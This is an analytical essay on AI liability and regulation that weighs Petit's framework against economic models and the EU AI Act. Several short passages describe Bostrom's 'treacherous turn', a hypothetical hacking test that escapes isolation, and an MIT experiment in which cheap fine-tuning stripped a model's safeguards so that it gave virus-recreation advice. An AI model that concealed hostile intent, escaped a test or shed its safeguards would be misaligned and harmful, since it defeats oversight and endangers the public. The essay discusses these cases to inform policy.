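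The product reform counts against the claim that existing law was enough, because lawmakers had to settle whether software counts as a product and ease the burden of proof. It supports the narrower claim that AI does not need its own liability law, since the same provisions apply to software in ordinary products such as toasters. The withdrawal is weak evidence for either view, because a proposal can fail for lack of agreement whether or not national fault rules work.

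Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are now split over bringing back the withdrawn AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, including some during testing and before commercial release. The product directive has a gap for these pre-release incidents, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an AI agent damages someone's computer during a test, the owner may therefore have to prove fault under national law, without the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have provided.

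## Systemic and existential effects: trials, regulation and bans

Petit proposes that regulators deal with systemic effects, but run trials before settling on a rule. In the 2016 slides, Petit calls a prior experiment indispensable for measuring what a technology does. Regulators would then study the results and either regulate or leave the matter to the courts without a new law.

In 2020 Petit and De Cooman divided the assessment into two stages. Officials first estimate the costs and benefits of each possible rule, then try rules in limited real-world zones and measure their actual costs and benefits. Petit and De Cooman give the example of Japan's Tokku zones, where robot makers can test their machines on public roads.

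The 2016 and 2020 versions propose testing slightly different things. Regulators can learn about a robot by watching it walk down a street in a Tokku zone. To learn about a rule, they have to compare places with and without it, such as two towns that use the same delivery robots but set different speed limits. Petit and De Cooman write of testing "regulatory options", but their only example is a test of robots.

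They list several tools that a legislature might consider, all in the form of questions:

| Effect | Possible tool |
|---|---|
| Harm: machines replace workers | A special tax on industries that automate heavily |
| Harm: nobody can explain a machine's choice in a moral dilemma | Safety standards that make its decisions traceable and open to audit |
| Harm: second-hand AI systems hold personal data | Privacy rules that protect previous owners |
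| Benefit: driverless cars work better on suitable roads | Subsidies for shared infrastructure |
| Benefit: lawsuits might deter useful inventions | Immunity for developers |
| Benefit: open research could make AI safer | Looser intellectual property rules |

The case for subsidies is that no carmaker wants to pay for a road its rivals can also use.

Some of these tools are hard to test in a small zone. If one town taxes automation, firms can move to the next town, and the trial measures relocation more than employment. Rare harms are also hard to measure in a trial. A fleet of driverless cars that killed one person per 7 million kilometres on average would still have about a 6% chance of completing a 20-million-kilometre trial without a death. To be 95% confident that the cars kill no more than one person per 200 million kilometres, regulators would need about 600 million kilometres without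 a death. Trials are better suited to frequent, local effects such as traffic congestion.

### Why a cap can work better than a tax

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out when a regulator should order a trial, using an economic model with two periods, one developer and a large population of identical households. Each user benefits from the developer's product but adds to a harm that falls on every household, such as fraud or political polarisation. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and the developer expects a smaller harm than society does. The developer can sell to a few users in the first period, learn from the results, and then release the product to everyone or withdraw it.

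Some developers will run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model. But developers who bear little of the harm will not test enough and will release too much.

The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a business for the harm it does to others. Suppose the product is worth €100 to each user. The regulator expects each user to cause €150 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only €50. If the state bills the developer afterwards for the actual harm, the developer expects to make €50 per user and releases the product to everyone. The regulator, however, expects society to lose €50 per user. The tax would work if the developer also expected €150 of harm.

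The state could instead charge the €150 in advance. This would prevent a full release, because the tax exceeds the price, but would not produce a trial of the right size. An optimistic developer expects good results and large profits later, so it will accept losses on more test users than a pessimistic one. The tax would therefore have to vary with each developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. Asking developers what they believe would not help, because the correct tax is higher for optimists, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist.

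Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of users. Let *b* be the benefit to one user and *h* the harm that society expects each additional user to do to each of *N* households. If the developer suffers χ times as much as a household, the regulator should allow immediate release when

*b* ≥ (*N* + χ)*h*.

If the benefit is smaller, the regulator allows a trial with a capped number of users and decides on full release after seeing the results. An unregulated developer would compare *b* only with χ times its own lower estimate of *h*, ignoring the *N* households. Because the developer wants at least as many users as the cap allows, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

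Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax would work equally well if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the right one, though such a tax is effectively a cap. They also measure welfare by society's beliefs, and if the optimistic developer turns out to be right, the trial only delays the benefits. They expect damages to work well where developers understand the risks better than regulators and the two sides largely agree. A tax on automation may therefore be reasonable once job losses are visible, but a tax is less suitable when the size of the harm is still disputed.

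The model supports Petit's use of trials, but under different conditions. Petit considers how many people an effect reaches and how long it lasts. In the model, a trial is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit and the results could change the decision, so a systemic effect that everyone expects to be mild needs no trial. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out a further difficulty: regulators often cannot know in advance whether a company will learn anything from testing, what it will learn, or how fast.

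Trials can also harm people who have nothing to do with them, even when the trials have no users. In the model, a test without users is harmless because this harm rises with the number of users. But a company might test whether an AI system can break into simulated computers, and a configuration error might connect the test to the internet. The system could then break into real computers that belong to someone else. A regulator who orders a trial therefore also needs to check that the test is isolated and settle who pays for any damage if it isn't.

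### Existernalities: acting without a trial

Petit's 2016 table marks trials as possible for systemic effects and impossible for existernalities. A trial that caused the catastrophe would leave nobody to study the results. A trial could also be misleading. Petit and De Cooman describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system seems harmless until it is strong enough to attack humans without warning.

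Researchers can, however, separately test some of the things that could contribute to a catastrophe, so "impossible" is too strong. For example, they can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, without anyone making it.

Guerreiro and colleagues partly agree with Petit. If a release is irreversible, their two-stage policy reduces to a single decision made before release, as Petit wants. But the regulator still has to compare harm and benefits, allowing products whose expected benefits at least equal their expected harm and forbidding the rest.

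Petit changed his position on who should decide about existernalities. In 2016 he proposed "social choice", meaning collective deliberation, for existernalities and expertise for the other two classes. By 2020 Petit and De Cooman wanted "a degree of expert and technocratic input", because they feared that frightened democracies would overreact. Ideally, they would have international organisations decide, since the danger is global, but they note that large memberships cause deadlock, as in the United Nations' long-running talks on autonomous weapons. They suggest that regional bodies such as the European Union might go first, and that technical standards organisations could help form early positions.

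They also report that the EU's expert group on AI failed to agree on "red lines" for autonomous weapons, research on AI consciousness, or scoring citizens, a setback for expert decision-making. EU legislators later settled one of these questions by banning social scoring in the AI Act. Experts are better placed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but how much people should give up to avoid it is a question of values, and the 2016 method seems better suited to that.

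### Does an irreversible loss excuse every mistake?

Petit and De Cooman dismiss objections to the cost of a ban by comparing two errors: banning something harmless (type I) and failing to stop a real existential danger (type II). Nobody could correct a type II error, because humanity would have disappeared. They conclude that this "excuses any and every type I error".

The argument depends on how large the loss is. A ban is worth its cost if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the ban would prevent the catastrophe, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *C* is the cost of the ban. Multiplying the figure of $7 million per death from Viscusi's American wage data by 8 billion people gives an *L* of $56,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A ban that cost $1 trillion would then be worth it if *p* were above about 1 in 56,000. If *L* is unlimited, the ban is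 worth it at any *p* above zero, whatever it costs.

If the loss is finite, the planner needs an estimate of *p*, and experts disagree widely about it. *Robust Technology Regulation* cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of forecasts of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. If one expert put *p* at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the ban, which costs $1 trillion, would be worth $56 trillion to the first and $0.56 trillion to the second, so only the first would support it.

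When a possible loss is unlimited, the estimate of its probability stops mattering. In *Rules for Robots*, the economist Broughel calls this problem "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's story of that name, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Broughel, who does not discuss Petit, objects that people use this reasoning to shut down debate, and wants evidence both that the danger exists and that the proposed remedy would work.

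Broughel's standard of evidence is hard to meet for an event that can happen only once. Broughel presumes that an AI catastrophe would have early signs, but a treacherous turn would have none. Still, Broughel accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Petit and Broughel would probably agree on that example.

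A ban can also make a catastrophe more likely. Broughel warns that it may stop careful developers while rogue states and terrorists carry on, and that a global surveillance regime to enforce it could itself threaten civilisation. If *L* is unlimited, even a tiny chance that the ban backfires counts as much as a tiny chance that it succeeds. The planner then cannot use the calculation to decide on a ban without knowing which chance is larger, and that requires the evidence Petit and De Cooman thought unnecessary.

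Another objection arises from the positive existernalities in their own scheme, such as space exploration. Suppose a ban on advanced AI prevented humanity from ever settling other planets, and a disaster later made Earth uninhabitable. The ban would have been a type I error with an existential cost. Petit and De Cooman write only that the cost of a type I error is "not necessarily" existential, which allows for this case but contradicts the claim that every such error is excusable.

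Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper. When discussing knee-jerk regulation, they call it a waste of time and resources to focus on "black swans", rare and extreme events that people can explain only afterwards. Eight pages later, they describe existernalities as black swans and recommend acting against them in advance.

Their argument still holds where it distinguishes reversible decisions from irreversible ones. A legislature can reverse a ban when it learns more, unless the delay has already destroyed something irreplaceable. This favours temporary bans with a review date, and it is a reason to accept more type I errors than usual, though not an unlimited number.

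### One model, three kinds of effect

A drone or a robot gardener does a few things, so a planner can list its effects. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can have all three kinds of effect at once. It might defame one person, replace thousands of clerks and help someone design a pathogen. Petit classifies effects rather than machines, so a court could hear the defamation claim while a regulator ran a trial to study the job losses. But a ban to prevent the pathogen would rule out that trial, because the trial requires releasing the model. The response to the existential effect then determines whether the model can be used at all, even for its benefits.

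In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue for regulating AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, as well as regulating its applications. They point out that models acquire abilities nobody programmed. ChatGPT's developers trained it on language, for example, but users found it could play chess well. Nobody fully understands how the models work internally, anyone can copy them cheaply, and they can increasingly act on their own. A regulator who waits for a particular application to appear may therefore act too late.

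Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meta had trained a model at an estimated cost of $5 million and built in safeguards against dangerous requests. When the researchers asked how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, the model refused. They then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the model gave them step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Even so, the case weighs against regulating only applications, because the danger came from a model that its developer had released with safeguards.

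This challenges Petit's method more than its underlying principle. Arbel and colleagues also justify regulation by AI's effects on society, but they want to regulate at the technology level because one model is the common source of many effects. Petit's test for liability can lead to a similar result, since the developer is often the cheapest cost avoider for a fault that appears in thousands of applications. But regulating at the technology level would also impose costs on developers of models that never harm anyone, which Petit's default of relying on existing law is meant to avoid.

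### What the EU chose

The EU's AI Act combines rules for particular uses with rules for general-purpose models. It became law in 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. These are the current dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
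| Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | By 2 August 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, none of which would end humanity. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. The EU banned them without first running the trials that Petit recommends for systemic effects. Trials would make little sense for some harms. The newest ban, for example, covers the sexual images that "nudification" apps create. Regulators could not learn much by testing these apps on volunteers, because the harm lies in the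 lack of consent.

The newest ban is also partly conditional. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from selling systems intended to produce such material. It also prohibits them from selling other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate precautions. For an ordinary image generator, the ban therefore works like a safety standard and doesn't stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

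The Act's sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision, resemble Petit's trial zones but serve a different purpose. Petit would use trials to decide whether to regulate at all. In the EU, the rules came first, and *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes the sandboxes' aims as fostering innovation and helping companies comply. Ahern also expects governments to struggle with building expertise, coordinating with one another and attracting companies. Sandboxes could still reveal a badly designed rule, but legislators would then have to amend it.

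The Act also uses "systemic" differently from Petit. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Recital 111 explains that a model can also pose systemic risk because of its reach in the EU market. Software that only sorts job applications could affect millions of people, which would make its effects systemic for Petit, but it could not pose a systemic risk under the Act because it is not a general-purpose model. The Act does not go as far as Arbel and colleagues want, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market.

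The Act has no separate class for existential effects. Its bans cover smaller, more familiar harms, while companies may sell the most capable models, which raise Petit's most serious concerns, if they meet additional obligations. This is nearly the reverse of Petit's approach, in which the largest dangers justify the earliest and strictest action.
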